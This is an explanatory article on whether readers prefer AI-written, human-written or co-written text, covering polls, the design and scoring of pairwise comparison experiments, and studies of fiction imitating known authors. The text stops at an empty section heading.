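# Do people prefer AI-written, human-written or co-written text, and why do their choices differ from what they say?

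## Three kinds of text and two kinds of preference

Researchers who study reader preference want to know whether people would rather read text written by a person, by a language model, or by both together. A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on language models, to write emails, news articles, school essays and short stories.

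Which text people prefer depends a good deal on how researchers ask. When a pollster asks in general terms, most people choose human work. About three in four Americans want humans to create their news and entertainment, and two in three want humans to make their marketing and art, according to Ipsos' *People still largely prefer humans to create content, not AI*. Ipsos had tracked the question for a couple of years and found little change. Yet readers who compare two texts without knowing who wrote them often pick the AI-written one. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), college-educated readers chose the AI excerpt for writing quality in 50 to 62 percent of trials, depending on the model.

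Readers with literary training tend to prefer human writing. In the same experiments, readers from Master of Fine Arts programmes, the usual American graduate degree for writers, showed a six- to eight-fold preference for the human excerpts when the models worked from prompts alone. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), which covers four collections of stories, reports similarly low support for AI among specialists. Literary critics preferred the AI text 13.12 percent of the time in one collection, and expert evaluators 2.16 percent in another. Those stories came from models of mid-2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages are out of date, but the puzzle still mostly concerns general readers.

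### Human-written, AI-written and co-written text

Human-written text is text that a person composed without a language model. Researchers can no longer assume that recent text meets this definition. For an experiment on research abstracts in *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) took their human-written examples from machine-learning papers dated October 2019 to October 2022. ChatGPT was not yet public, so the people who wrote those papers were unlikely to have had a model's help.

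AI-written text is text that a language model generated from a prompt, with no human editing of the wording. The prompt is the instruction a user types, together with any material the user supplies. It can be a single line or contain nearly everything the text will say. For example, Akpinar and colleagues gave their model an entire research paper and had it write the abstract. They then fixed some mathematical symbols by hand, but this changed only the typography, so the abstracts still count as AI-written.

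Co-written text has contributions from both a person and a language model. The term covers very different working arrangements, so readers need to know who drafted and who edited to interpret a result about co-written text.

In one common arrangement, a person drafts and the AI edits. The AI may only correct grammar, or it may replace nearly every sentence. Akpinar and colleagues' "LLM-edited" abstracts (LLM stands for large language model) are closer to a full rewrite, because the model was prompted to rewrite the human original to fit a publisher's guidelines on length and content.

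The AI can also write the draft and a person edit it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers received a paragraph from a model and had to edit it until it reflected their own opinion. They made so few edits, and such small ones, that in one of the studies the researchers dropped their planned measure of how much the text changed and recorded only whether each writer had edited it. A paragraph that a person reads and approves without changing is AI-written text, however carefully they considered it.

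A person and a model can also write a text by taking turns. A novelist might write an opening, have the model continue it, cut half of what it produces and carry on from there. After a few rounds nobody can say who drafted and who edited, so the researcher has to describe the sequence of turns instead.

People who use AI for writing usually write the text themselves and have the AI revise it, judging by a YouGov survey of 1,147 US adult citizens in August 2025. Sixty percent said they never used AI for writing. Among those who did, 48 percent used it to revise particular sentences or phrases, 33 percent to revise whole documents and 35 percent to write parts of them. Only 18 percent had AI write a whole document that they then edited, and 8 percent sent AI-written documents unedited. Use had grown a year later, according to YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*. The share who never used AI to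 write had fallen to 51 percent, and the share who used it at least weekly had risen from 12 to 17 percent.

Half of the AI users in the 2025 poll used it to get ideas. Text written this way is hard to classify as human-written or co-written, because the person writes every word but some of the content may come from the model.

Disputes over these boundaries can have serious consequences. Akpinar and colleagues recount that the University of Minnesota expelled a PhD student in early 2025, accusing him of using a language model to write exam answers. He maintained that he had used AI tools only to check his grammar, which is at most the lightest form of co-writing.

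### Stated and measured preference

A stated preference is a person's answer when asked which source of text they generally prefer. They see no text and must imagine one, so two people who give the same answer may be imagining different things, such as a newspaper column and a chatbot's reply.

A measured preference is one that a researcher infers from how readers respond to actual texts. Researchers usually use pairwise comparisons, in which readers see two texts for the same task and pick the better one, and the researcher counts how often they pick each kind. Readers can also rate texts singly on a scale or rank several. In *How Creative is AI writing?*, a study of AI-generated and collaborative fiction, Asano and Bastos had fifty-eight people with backgrounds in creative writing rank the endings of Japanese stories across four conditions.

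A report of readers' preferences also needs to say what they were asked to judge, because their preference can change with the question. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, general readers favoured the AI excerpts for writing quality but showed no significant preference when judging how faithfully an excerpt captured a style.

Economists make a similar distinction between the preferences people state and those their choices reveal, and the two can differ even on matters unrelated to authorship. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), fifty people who handle email at work compared pairs of situations and chose the one in which they would rather have AI draft the message. They then ranked the considerations by importance. Their rankings were a poor guide to the choices they had just made. Only the effort of composing the email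 reliably predicted those choices, and urgency predicted almost nothing.

Stated and measured preferences are both real. In a survey, people can express a view about honesty, or about who ought to earn a living from writing, which a choice between two paragraphs would not show. When they choose between paragraphs, they can react to wording in ways they could not have described in advance.

### What the reader knows about the source

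Measured preferences vary with what the researcher tells readers about who or what wrote the text. In a blind condition, the researcher doesn't name the source. In a labelled condition, the researcher names the true source. In a swapped condition, the researcher names the wrong one, labelling AI-written text as human-written or human-written text as AI-written.

Swapping labels involves deceiving people, but researchers do it because labelled pairs alone are ambiguous. If the human label always accompanies the human text, a reader who picks that text may have liked the words or the label. When the same text appears under different labels, any difference in the verdict must come from the label, and this difference is called the label effect. University of Michigan researchers found a label effect for co-written text. People judged creative writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they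 believed AI had assisted with it, even where the content was identical, according to the Alumni Association of the University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026).

"Blind" means only that nobody has told readers the source, and they may still guess it correctly. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform and judged which looked more human-written and which they would rather like or endorse. They judged answers that a model produced directly to be less human-looking in 93.3 percent of comparisons, but still chose them in 60.4 percent of the preference judgments. Both questions appeared on the same screen, so one may have influenced the other, but many of these readers clearly preferred the AI answer without mistaking it for a person's.

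Some experiments ask readers to guess who wrote a text. Akpinar and colleagues told one group of readers who had written each abstract and asked the other group to estimate how involved a language model was. The second group is blind in the sense used here, but its members were thinking about authorship as they read, which someone reading a magazine may not be.

### One reader's answers

A pollster asks a hypothetical reader, Marta, whether she would rather read stories by people or by AI, and she says people. A week later she reads two unlabelled stories and picks the one that a model wrote. Then she reads a similar pair with true labels and picks the human one. Her preferences could have stayed the same throughout, as a little arithmetic shows.

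Suppose that Marta would give the AI-written story 7 points and the human-written story 6 based on wording alone, and that knowing a person wrote a story is worth 2 more points to her.

| What Marta sees | Human-written story | AI-written story | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind pair | 6 | 7 | AI-written |
| Labelled pair | 6 + 2 = 8 | 7 | Human-written |
| Swapped pair | 6 | 7 + 2 = 9 | AI-written |

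The same tastes also explain Marta's survey answer. With no stories in front of her, she imagines two of equal merit, so the 2 points she gives a human author lead her to choose the human-written one. She picks the AI text in a blind pair whenever its wording is better, but in a labelled pair only when its wording is better by more than those 2 points. A researcher who ran only the blind comparison would not learn how much she values a human author.

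In the swapped pair the AI text has both advantages, and some evidence suggests that real readers behave this way. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University recruited 1,682 adults to read short stories under true or false labels. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that three of the stories were by human authors and three by ChatGPT. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6 percent higher for quality and 8 percent higher for engagement, and that their ratings of AI stories rose by a further 3 percent when they believed a human had written them.

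Marta's sums assume that she reads the words in the same way whatever the label, which is doubtful. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people read identical metaphors under the name of a famous twentieth-century poet or of a computer program. They found the metaphors more meaningful, understood them faster and interpreted them more richly under the poet's name. If a label can do that, it changes the 7 and the 6 themselves, and a fixed bonus for human authorship won't capture the whole effect. Marta may also have told the pollster "people" because she expected AI stories to be dull. Her answers would then still be consistent, but her answer to the pollster would be based on a wrong prediction, and experience could change it.

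### Disclosure and training

Publishers must decide what to tell readers about their use of AI. When YouGov polled 2,014 British adults in February 2026, 71 percent thought that print and online media should disclose the use of AI to summarise articles, and 60 percent wanted disclosure even where a model had only supplied ideas. Proofreading, at 49 percent, was the only use without majority support for disclosure. Akpinar and colleagues list some computer science conferences that prohibit "blind text generation", others that explicitly permit a model to edit or polish, and others with no rule. They also note that disclosure often lowers readers' trust. A publisher that relied only on blind tests could therefore overestimate how well readers would receive AI text with the label that most of them want.

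Companies that build language models train them on preference data, which are records of which of two or more responses to the same prompt a judge, usually a person, considered better. In the standard procedure, developers start with a model that has already learned to predict text, have it produce two answers to a prompt, and ask an annotator to pick one. They use many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. Developers also use pairwise choices to rank finished models, for instance on public leaderboards where visitors vote between two answers before learning which models wrote them.

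In most of these comparisons, models wrote both texts, so the data can't reflect a general preference for human authors. They reflect something closer to Marta's blind choice, a reaction to the wording. Training then strengthens whatever qualities win such choices, including ones that annotators reward without noticing. A model that beats human writers in a blind experiment has therefore usually had long training for that kind of contest, while the human writers have had none. Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University quoted in Il Foglio, says that models learn to be average, inoffensive and accommodating, and so can appeal to almost anyone. If Jones is right, the qualities that give a text wide appeal may work against literary distinction, which would fit the split between general readers and those with literary training.

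## How a pairwise comparison is set up and scored

Before readers see any text, researchers must choose the writing tasks, find or commission human texts, generate texts to compare with them, lay out each pair and write the question readers will answer. A poor decision at any of these steps can produce a clear preference that a fairer design would not show.

### Prompts and human texts

The writing tasks should resemble the kind of writing the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, since a win for AI in product descriptions is poor evidence about short stories. They should also be hard enough to reveal differences between the writers. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, had a language model rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by visitors' votes. Draws were about 37 percent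 more likely on the easiest requests and 35 percent more likely on the most objective ones. An experiment built from simple factual questions could therefore find no preference between two writers whose essays readers would easily tell apart.

Researchers can collect existing human texts or pay people to write new ones. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models that choose products or papers on someone's behalf favour items that other models have described, and used human judges as a baseline. Its human texts were existing descriptions of 109 products from an e-commerce site and the abstracts of 100 scientific papers. The revised version, published as *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), added 250 film plot summaries.

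If the human texts are weak, AI can win without writing well. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) defended their choice of human texts, arguing that online sellers often hire professionals, academics work hard on their abstracts, and many other sites reuse Wikipedia's plot summaries. This is a good argument that the texts are typical of what people come across, but it doesn't show how AI would do against the best human writers. Testing that would require different texts.

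*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* comes closer to answering that question. Its authors paid writers from leading Master of Fine Arts programmes $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words and set no time limit. Writers and models received the same prompt, which contained twenty sample passages by a well-known author, a description of that author's style and a detailed account of what the new excerpt should contain.

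### Generating the rivals

The AI needs the same information as the human writer, or readers may choose based on the facts instead of the writing. Laurito and colleagues had GPT-4 reduce each human product description to a plain list of features, without the sales language. A model then wrote a new description from the list without seeing the seller's prose. For the films, they gave the models only a title and a year. The plot details had to come from the models' training, so the summaries could differ from Wikipedia's in content as well as style.

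The wording of the prompt also affects the result. When Laurito and colleagues asked for an advertisement that would attract buyers, the model tended to overstate the product's merits more than the human sellers did, so they added a second prompt that asked only for a product listing. A careless prompt can make a capable model look bad, and a result from one prompt shows only how the model writes in response to that prompt.

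For co-written text, the researcher must also control how long the writers have. If co-writers spend an hour on a story and solo writers spend twenty minutes, readers may prefer the co-written story because of the extra time. Published studies can also label co-written text as AI-generated. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) had models rephrase the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles for readability. They called the results AI-generated, but the texts were co-written, since a person drafted each paragraph and a model rewrote it. The study's other two tasks, summarising news articles and arguing for a position, did produce AI-written text.

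Models give a different answer each time, so researchers are tempted to generate several and use the best, which can greatly raise the AI's win rate. Suppose a model and a person write equally well on average, with the same spread in quality, and readers always recognise the better text. A randomly chosen AI text would beat a human text half the time. The best of ten AI texts would win 10 times in 11, or 91 percent of the time, because the human text wins only if it is the best of all eleven. Researchers who select outputs should say how, and should let the human writers discard drafts as well.

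### Length, format and position

Readers may prefer a longer text because it contains more, so researchers usually try to match lengths. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, the abstracts that models wrote without a word limit were two to three times as long as the human ones. Adding a target length to the prompt made the lengths roughly equal.

Zhu and colleagues also asked for texts of similar length, but their AI summaries averaged 44 words and the human summaries 36. This difference may explain part of why AI did best at summarising among readers who saw no labels, with 55 percent of choices against about 51 percent in the other two tasks. Formatting should also match, because headings, bullet points or bold type in only one of the texts can influence the choice and reveal which text a model wrote.

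The researcher should randomise which text appears first, or show each pair in both orders. Otherwise a habit of picking the first text would look like a preference for whichever kind of writing usually came first. This habit can be strong in language models used as judges. In tests by Laurito and colleagues, GPT-4 picked the first film summary 73 percent of the time.

Randomising stops this habit from favouring one side, but the habit still hides part of the real preference. Laurito and colleagues give an example. A judge picks the first text 80 percent of the time whatever it contains, and in the other 20 percent picks the AI text nine times out of ten. With the order balanced, the AI text wins half of the careless choices and 90 percent of the careful ones:

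0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

The researcher would report a win rate of 58 percent, even though the judge picks the AI text 90 percent of the time when the content affects its choice. Bored or hurried human readers would pull a win rate towards 50 percent in the same way.

### The question and the readers

The wording of the question should not favour either kind of text. Zhu and colleagues asked a different question for each task. For the Wikipedia paragraphs, they asked, "Which paragraph is better in terms of readability?" This favoured the rewritten version, because they had told the models to improve readability. The result therefore does not show a general preference for AI writing.

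The order of questions can also affect which text readers choose. In the unlabelled condition, Zhu and colleagues asked readers to guess which text a person had written and then to pick the one they preferred, so the guess may have influenced the preference.

Researchers often recruit readers through websites that pay people for short tasks, and some of them rush. Zhu and colleagues used Amazon Mechanical Turk and discarded answers that took less than 20 seconds. The fiction researchers recruited their general readers through a similar site, Prolific, and excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. Both limits exclude only extremely fast responses. Reading two 450-word excerpts would take almost four minutes at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. The fiction researchers' better safeguard was to require two or three sentences explaining each choice. They looked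 for explanations that were generic or contradicted the choice, and used AI-detection software to exclude people who had a chatbot write their explanations.

### Win rates and ties

The simplest score is the win rate, the share of comparisons that one kind of text wins. If readers can answer that they have no preference, the researcher must choose whether to count a tie as a win for neither side, leave it out of the total, or count it as half a win for each.

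The human judgments in Laurito and colleagues' 2024 preprint show how much this matters. For product descriptions by GPT-4, the judges chose the AI text 59 times and the human text 138 times, and had no preference 17 times, which makes 214 judgments. The AI win rate is 59/214 = 27.6 percent with ties counted in the total, 59/197 = 29.9 percent with ties dropped, and (59 + 8.5)/214 = 31.5 percent with ties split. The same calculation for the paper abstracts gives these results:

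| Texts compared with human ones | AI chosen | Human chosen | No preference | AI win rate, ties counted | Ties dropped | Ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 product descriptions | 59 | 138 | 17 | 27.6% | 29.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4 abstracts | 167 | 88 | 24 | 59.9% | 65.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-3.5 abstracts | 114 | 100 | 35 | 45.8% | 53.3% | 52.8% |

The human-written product descriptions win clearly under every scoring rule, but the apparent winner for the GPT-3.5 abstracts depends on the rule. Judges picked the AI abstract more often than the human one, yet the preprint reports a ratio of 0.46, which looks like a human win because the total includes ties.

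In the preprint, Laurito and colleagues dropped answers in which a language model made no clear choice but kept ties from human judges, which widened the gap they were trying to measure between models and people. GPT-4 chose GPT-4's abstracts 77 percent of the time, compared with a reported 60 percent for human judges, a gap of 17 points. With ties dropped for both, the gap is under 12 points.

In the published version, people preferred GPT-4's text in 36 percent of comparisons for products, 61 percent for abstracts and 58 percent for films. Language models preferred it in 89, 78 and 70 percent. Laurito and colleagues call the human test preliminary because it relied on thirteen research assistants, with six judging each dataset. Kulveit and colleagues agree that it needs larger and more varied panels. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so these figures are more useful for explaining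 the method than for predicting what readers would choose now.

Some researchers, including Zhu and colleagues, avoid ties by forcing readers to choose. Readers with no preference then have to guess, which on average has the same effect as splitting ties evenly. But a result of 50 percent could then mean that no reader had a preference or that two equally large groups had strong, opposite preferences. If researchers allow ties and publish the number of votes for each text and the number of ties, others can handle the ties however they prefer.

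### The Bradley-Terry model

With more than two kinds of text, researchers often want a single scale. The Bradley-Terry model gives each source i a positive strength, s_i, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so one of them can be set to 1. An equivalent version uses ratings, where each rating r_i is the logarithm of s_i, and the chance of winning depends on the difference between two ratings:

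P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_j − r_i))

Chatbot Arena has used this version to rank models.

In an invented example, co-written text beats human-written text 60 percent of the time and AI-written text 55 percent of the time. Human-written text is assigned a strength of 1.

- Co-written text wins 60 comparisons with human-written text for every 40 it loses, so its strength is 60/40 = 1.5.
- It wins 55 comparisons with AI-written text for every 45 it loses, so its strength is 55/45 = 1.222 times that of AI-written text. AI-written text therefore has a strength of 1.5/1.222 = 1.227.
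- The model predicts that AI-written text beats human-written text 1.227/(1.227 + 1) = 55.1 percent of the time.

The researcher gets this last figure without showing anyone an AI-written text next to a human-written one, which greatly reduces the number of comparisons a large study needs. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* spread 750 choices across the 120 possible pairs of 16 email situations. That is about six choices per pair, too few to say much about any one pair. But each situation appeared in about 94 choices, and the model combined these into one strength per situation.

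The prediction can be wrong because the model uses a single scale to explain every choice. Suppose co-written text beats human-written text 60 percent of the time, human-written beats AI-written 60 percent of the time, and AI-written beats co-written 60 percent of the time. The first two results imply that co-written text is stronger than AI-written text, but the third implies the opposite, so no set of strengths fits all three. The best fit makes all three strengths equal and predicts 50 percent for every pair, so it captures none of the preferences in the data.

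Such a cycle doesn't require anyone to be confused. Imagine three readers with these orders of preference:

| Reader | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Co-written | Human-written | AI-written |
| Ben | Human-written | AI-written | Co-written |
| Chloe | AI-written | Co-written | Human-written |

Co-written text beats human-written text by two votes to one, human-written beats AI-written by the same margin, and AI-written beats co-written by the same margin, so the results form a cycle. A single reader can also produce a cycle by judging several qualities separately and choosing the text that wins on more of them. A researcher who relies on the model should therefore run at least some direct comparisons of every pair and check them against its predictions.

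The basic Bradley-Terry model does not allow for ties, so researchers commonly count each one as half a win (*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, 2024). But *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that Bradley-Terry rankings performed poorly when a large share of comparisons were ties.

Other models estimate ties directly. The Rao-Kupper model changes the formula to s_i / (s_i + ν s_j), where ν is at least 1 and a larger ν means more ties. Fitted to the GPT-4 product descriptions above, it gives the human text about 2.2 times the strength of the AI text, with ν at about 1.2. In both this model and another by Davidson, ties become more common as the two strengths get closer.

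A draw in a pairwise comparison doesn't necessarily mean that the two writers are equally good. It may show only that the task was easy. In the Chatbot Arena data that Tang and colleagues studied, between 30 and 40 percent of comparisons were draws, and draws were almost as common between models with very different ratings as between models with similar ones. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings made predictions of later results 0.5 to 3 percent more accurate, in relative terms, depending on the rating system. These comparisons were all between models, so the pattern may differ when one of the writers is human.

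### Odds ratios

Many papers report odds ratios instead of win rates. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a win rate of 60 percent means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. If AI wins 60 percent of the time among general readers and 30 percent among critics, the odds are 1.5 and 0.43, and the odds ratio is 3.5. But general readers choose AI twice as often as critics do, not 3.5 times as often.

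The fiction study's odds ratios need careful reading because the study enters each judgment as two rows of data, one for the AI excerpt and one for the human excerpt, and compares the odds that each is chosen. If the AI excerpt is chosen with probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p) and the human excerpt's odds are (1 − p)/p. The ratio of the first to the second is (p/(1 − p))², the square of the ordinary odds.

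Among readers with literary training, the odds ratio for writing quality was 0.13 when the models worked from prompts alone. This ratio is the square of the ordinary odds that AI won. Its square root is about 0.36, which corresponds to a win rate of about 27 percent, not the 12 percent or so that 0.13 would give if read as ordinary odds. The paper's "six- to eight-fold preference" for human excerpts is on the same squared scale. These readers still strongly preferred the human excerpt, choosing it about two and a half times as often as the AI one.

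### Repeated judgments

Experiments usually collect several judgments from each reader, and these are not independent. A reader who dislikes ornate prose will mark it down in every pair, so their tenth answer adds less information than the first answer from a new reader.

Suppose that twenty readers judge ten pairs each and choose the AI text in 58 percent of the 200 judgments. If all 200 were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 points and AI would seem to be ahead. But if answers from the same reader have a correlation of 0.2, a standard correction divides the number of judgments by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 71 independent judgments. The margin grows to almost 12 points, and the lead could easily be chance. Statisticians call each reader's answers a cluster and use clustered standard errors to make this kind of correction.

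Judgments of the same text are also related. If a hundred people read one very good AI story, the researcher learns a lot about that story but little about AI stories in general. The fiction researchers clustered their results by reader, but when they tested models trained further on individual authors' books, the 2,160 judgments of writing quality involved only thirty AI excerpts. Their margins of error don't fully reflect how the results might have differed if the models had produced thirty other excerpts. An analysis can account for variation among both readers and texts, but once each text has a reasonable number of judgments, adding texts usually helps more than adding readers.

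### Agreement between readers

Researchers also measure how often different readers make the same choice about the same pair. Two people who choose at random will agree half the time, so the usual measure, Fleiss' kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means readers always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than by chance. In the fiction study, kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 among readers with literary training and from 0.08 to 0.26 among general readers. If chance agreement is 50 percent, a kappa of 0.08 means two readers of the same pair agree 54 percent of the time.

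Low agreement can mean that readers were careless, that the texts were almost equally good, or that people wanted different things from them. There can still be a clear overall preference. If every reader has a 70 percent chance of picking the AI text in every pair, two readers agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time. That is exactly the chance level when AI receives 70 percent of the votes, so kappa is zero even though AI is clearly ahead.

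When readers agree little, the win rate describes the group but poorly predicts any one reader's choice. It also takes many readers to find out which text in a particular pair is more popular. The fiction researchers had 19 to 21 general readers for each pair, but only three with literary training. Zhu and colleagues had three readers per pair, which is enough to estimate an average over hundreds of pairs but not to determine which text is more popular in any one of them.

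### Single ratings and rankings

Rating texts one at a time is closer to ordinary reading than comparing them, since people rarely see two versions side by side. It can also show that both texts are bad, which a pairwise choice can't. But people use scales differently. A generous reader may give two stories 9 and 8 while a strict reader gives them 5 and 4, though both prefer the first by one point. Pairwise choices avoid this problem and make small differences easier to detect.

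Pairwise choices also don't record how strongly each reader prefers one text, which can change the result. Suppose six readers rate an AI story 7 and a human story 6, while four readers rate the AI story 3 and the human story 8. The AI story wins 60 percent of the pairwise choices, but its average rating is 5.4 against 6.8 for the human story, because the six readers prefer it by only one point and the other four prefer the human story by five. Even one person's preference can reverse depending on whether they see the texts together or separately.

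Ranking three texts gives the researcher three pairwise results from one task, and one reader's ranking can't contain a cycle. But the reader has to keep three texts in mind, and the three results are related, so they don't count as independent judgments.

Rankings also show what share of readers put each text first, which can differ considerably from its win rate. In the invented example above, the strengths were 1.5 for co-written text, 1.227 for AI-written text and 1 for human-written text. If the same strengths govern first choices among all three, 40 percent of readers (1.5/3.727) would put co-written text first, even though it would win more than half of its direct comparisons with each of the other two.

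## AI-written against human-written text when readers do not know the source

General readers who compare short, unlabelled texts tend to favour the AI-written one by a modest margin. Readers with literary training usually prefer human writing by a wide margin, although one experiment reversed this by training a model on the books of the author it had to imitate. Outside fiction, the results vary. Researchers preferred AI-written titles for scientific papers, patients at an eye clinic were split almost evenly between AI-written and human-written discharge notes, and people in a training simulation mostly preferred lines written by a human scriptwriter.

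### Fiction in the style of known authors

The most detailed evidence comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, which collected 10,920 judgments from 28 readers with MFA training and 516 college-educated general readers. The MFA-trained readers also wrote the human excerpts, but none judged their own. They and the AI models imitated fifty well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Cormac McCarthy. Readers judged which excerpt was better written or, when shown the author's original passage, which was closer to it in style.

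In the first part, three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote from prompts alone. MFA readers chose the AI excerpt for writing quality about 27 percent of the time, and general readers chose it about 57 percent of the time.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on chosen text. They bought the e-books of thirty living authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn these descriptions back into the author's prose. They left the passage that the human writers had imitated out of the training data, gave the trained copy a description of it, and checked that the excerpt it wrote did not repeat the author's sentences.

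After fine-tuning, both groups favoured the AI excerpts on both questions. The win rates below allow for the study's squared scale:

| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | AI win rate | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | AI win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA readers, writing quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| MFA readers, closeness of style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, writing quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
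| General readers, closeness of style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The MFA readers' new preference on quality is the least certain of these results, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 52 to 63 percent for the win rate.

The fine-tuned model had trained on each author's complete works, on average 583 times as much text as the prompt contained. The writers had only the samples in the prompt, though they could choose authors they already knew. The experiment therefore shows that a specialised model can imitate an author better than skilled writers can from a few samples. It is weaker evidence about how well those writers would do in their own voices.

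Besides the training, the two parts of the experiment differed in scope. The first pooled three models and fifty authors, while the second used one model and thirty authors. Comparing results for the same author partly corrects for this. Fine-tuning increased how often readers chose the AI text for quality for 24 of the 30 authors. The median gain was 13 percentage points, and results ranged from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 46. The gain did not visibly depend on how much the author had published. Each trained model supplied only one excerpt, so an unusually good or bad result for one author may be due to chance.

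The researchers argue that fine-tuning won over MFA readers by removing habits typical of AI prose. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The more strongly it flagged a prompted excerpt, the less likely MFA readers were to choose it, but this was not true of general readers. Cliché density accounted for only about 16 percent of this link among MFA readers, and the three stylistic features the researchers tested accounted for 25 percent in total. Clichés probably put these readers off to some extent, but most of the link remains unexplained.

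### What trained and general readers look for

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the reasons that readers in this experiment gave for their choices, using the same MFA readers and 131 general readers. The paper counts the excerpt chosen by most readers as the winner of each pair. MFA readers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7 percent of pairs when the AI was prompted, and the AI excerpt in 62.2 percent after it was fine-tuned. Majority voting tends to widen a lead because a two-to-one split counts as a full win, so the 82.7 percent is higher than the roughly 73 percent of individual judgments that favoured the human writers.

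General readers mostly praised writing that flowed well, was organised and easy to follow. They called passages moving or beautiful without saying why. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for long sentences. MFA readers wrote more, averaging 126 words against general readers' 79, and discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives, imagery and rhythm. They objected to prose that explained what the dialogue had already made clear. But their standards partly overlapped with those of general readers. After learning that they had chosen AI excerpts, one writer worried about having looked "primarily for just readability".

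*The Reader is the Metric* examines the same difference by measuring seventeen features of 1,471 stories, including sentence length, range of vocabulary, ease of reading, spread of topics and variation in emotional tone. For each of 101 readers, the researchers trained a small program to predict which of two stories the reader had scored higher, using only the differences in these features. The features that helped most with the prediction formed that reader's profile. An algorithm then sorted the profiles into two groups without using the readers' backgrounds. One group was mostly general readers, and the other was mostly critics and professional writers.

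Sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading mattered more in the general readers' profiles. In the collection where these readers often favoured AI, the AI texts had more complex sentences and a wider vocabulary, yet scored as easier to read on a standard index based on syllables. Range of themes, sentence rhythm, variety of rhetorical devices and emotional tone mattered more in the experts' profiles. The human stories that experts favoured were less cheerful, varied more in mood and had looser links between neighbouring sentences. General readers who want prose that is easy to follow might well see those looser links as a fault.

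Support for AI in these collections falls as the readers' expertise rises. It was 57.59 percent among business students, 22.95 percent among literature students, and much lower still among the critics and other experts. But the more expert readers also compared AI with better human writers. The business students compared a small model with average writers, and some of them had information about authorship. The critics compared GPT-4 with the novelist Patricio Pron, and the other experts compared models from 2023 or earlier with stories from *The New Yorker*. These percentages therefore cannot separate the effect of the readers' expertise from the effect of the writers' skill. The fiction study can, because both of its groups of readers judged the same pairs.

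### Italian stories against Moravia

*Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that compared AI with a famous author and used whole stories. Volunteers at a public library in Mortara, in northern Italy, received three stories with the titles removed. One was Alberto Moravia's "L'incosciente", published in 1954. ChatGPT-4o wrote the other two from prompts that asked it to emulate the plot and style of Moravia's story. Eighteen of the twenty participants scored all three stories out of 10.

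Moravia's story averaged 6.83 and the AI stories 7.33 and 7.42. Counting ties, Moravia's story came first six times and the AI stories nine and seven times. If readers had liked all three stories equally, his would have received about seven of these 22 first places. Individual scores typically varied by about two points, so a half-point difference among eighteen readers could easily be due to chance. We can conclude at most that Moravia's story had no large advantage with these readers. A different story by him might have done better or worse.

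Readers praised the humour and narrative voice of Moravia's story, but many found it slow. They called the AI stories fluid and emotionally effective, and sometimes predictable or preachy. Both AI stories reminded people of Cesare Pavese, a contemporary of Moravia's. The real Moravia reminded one reader of a living English author, evidently Nick Hornby from the description. Nobody mentioned the grammatical errors and English-influenced phrasing that Farrell had noted in the AI stories in earlier work with translators. The volunteers were not told that AI was involved, but one guessed it, identified both AI stories and still gave them a 5 and a 7.

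### Titles, discharge notes and dialogue

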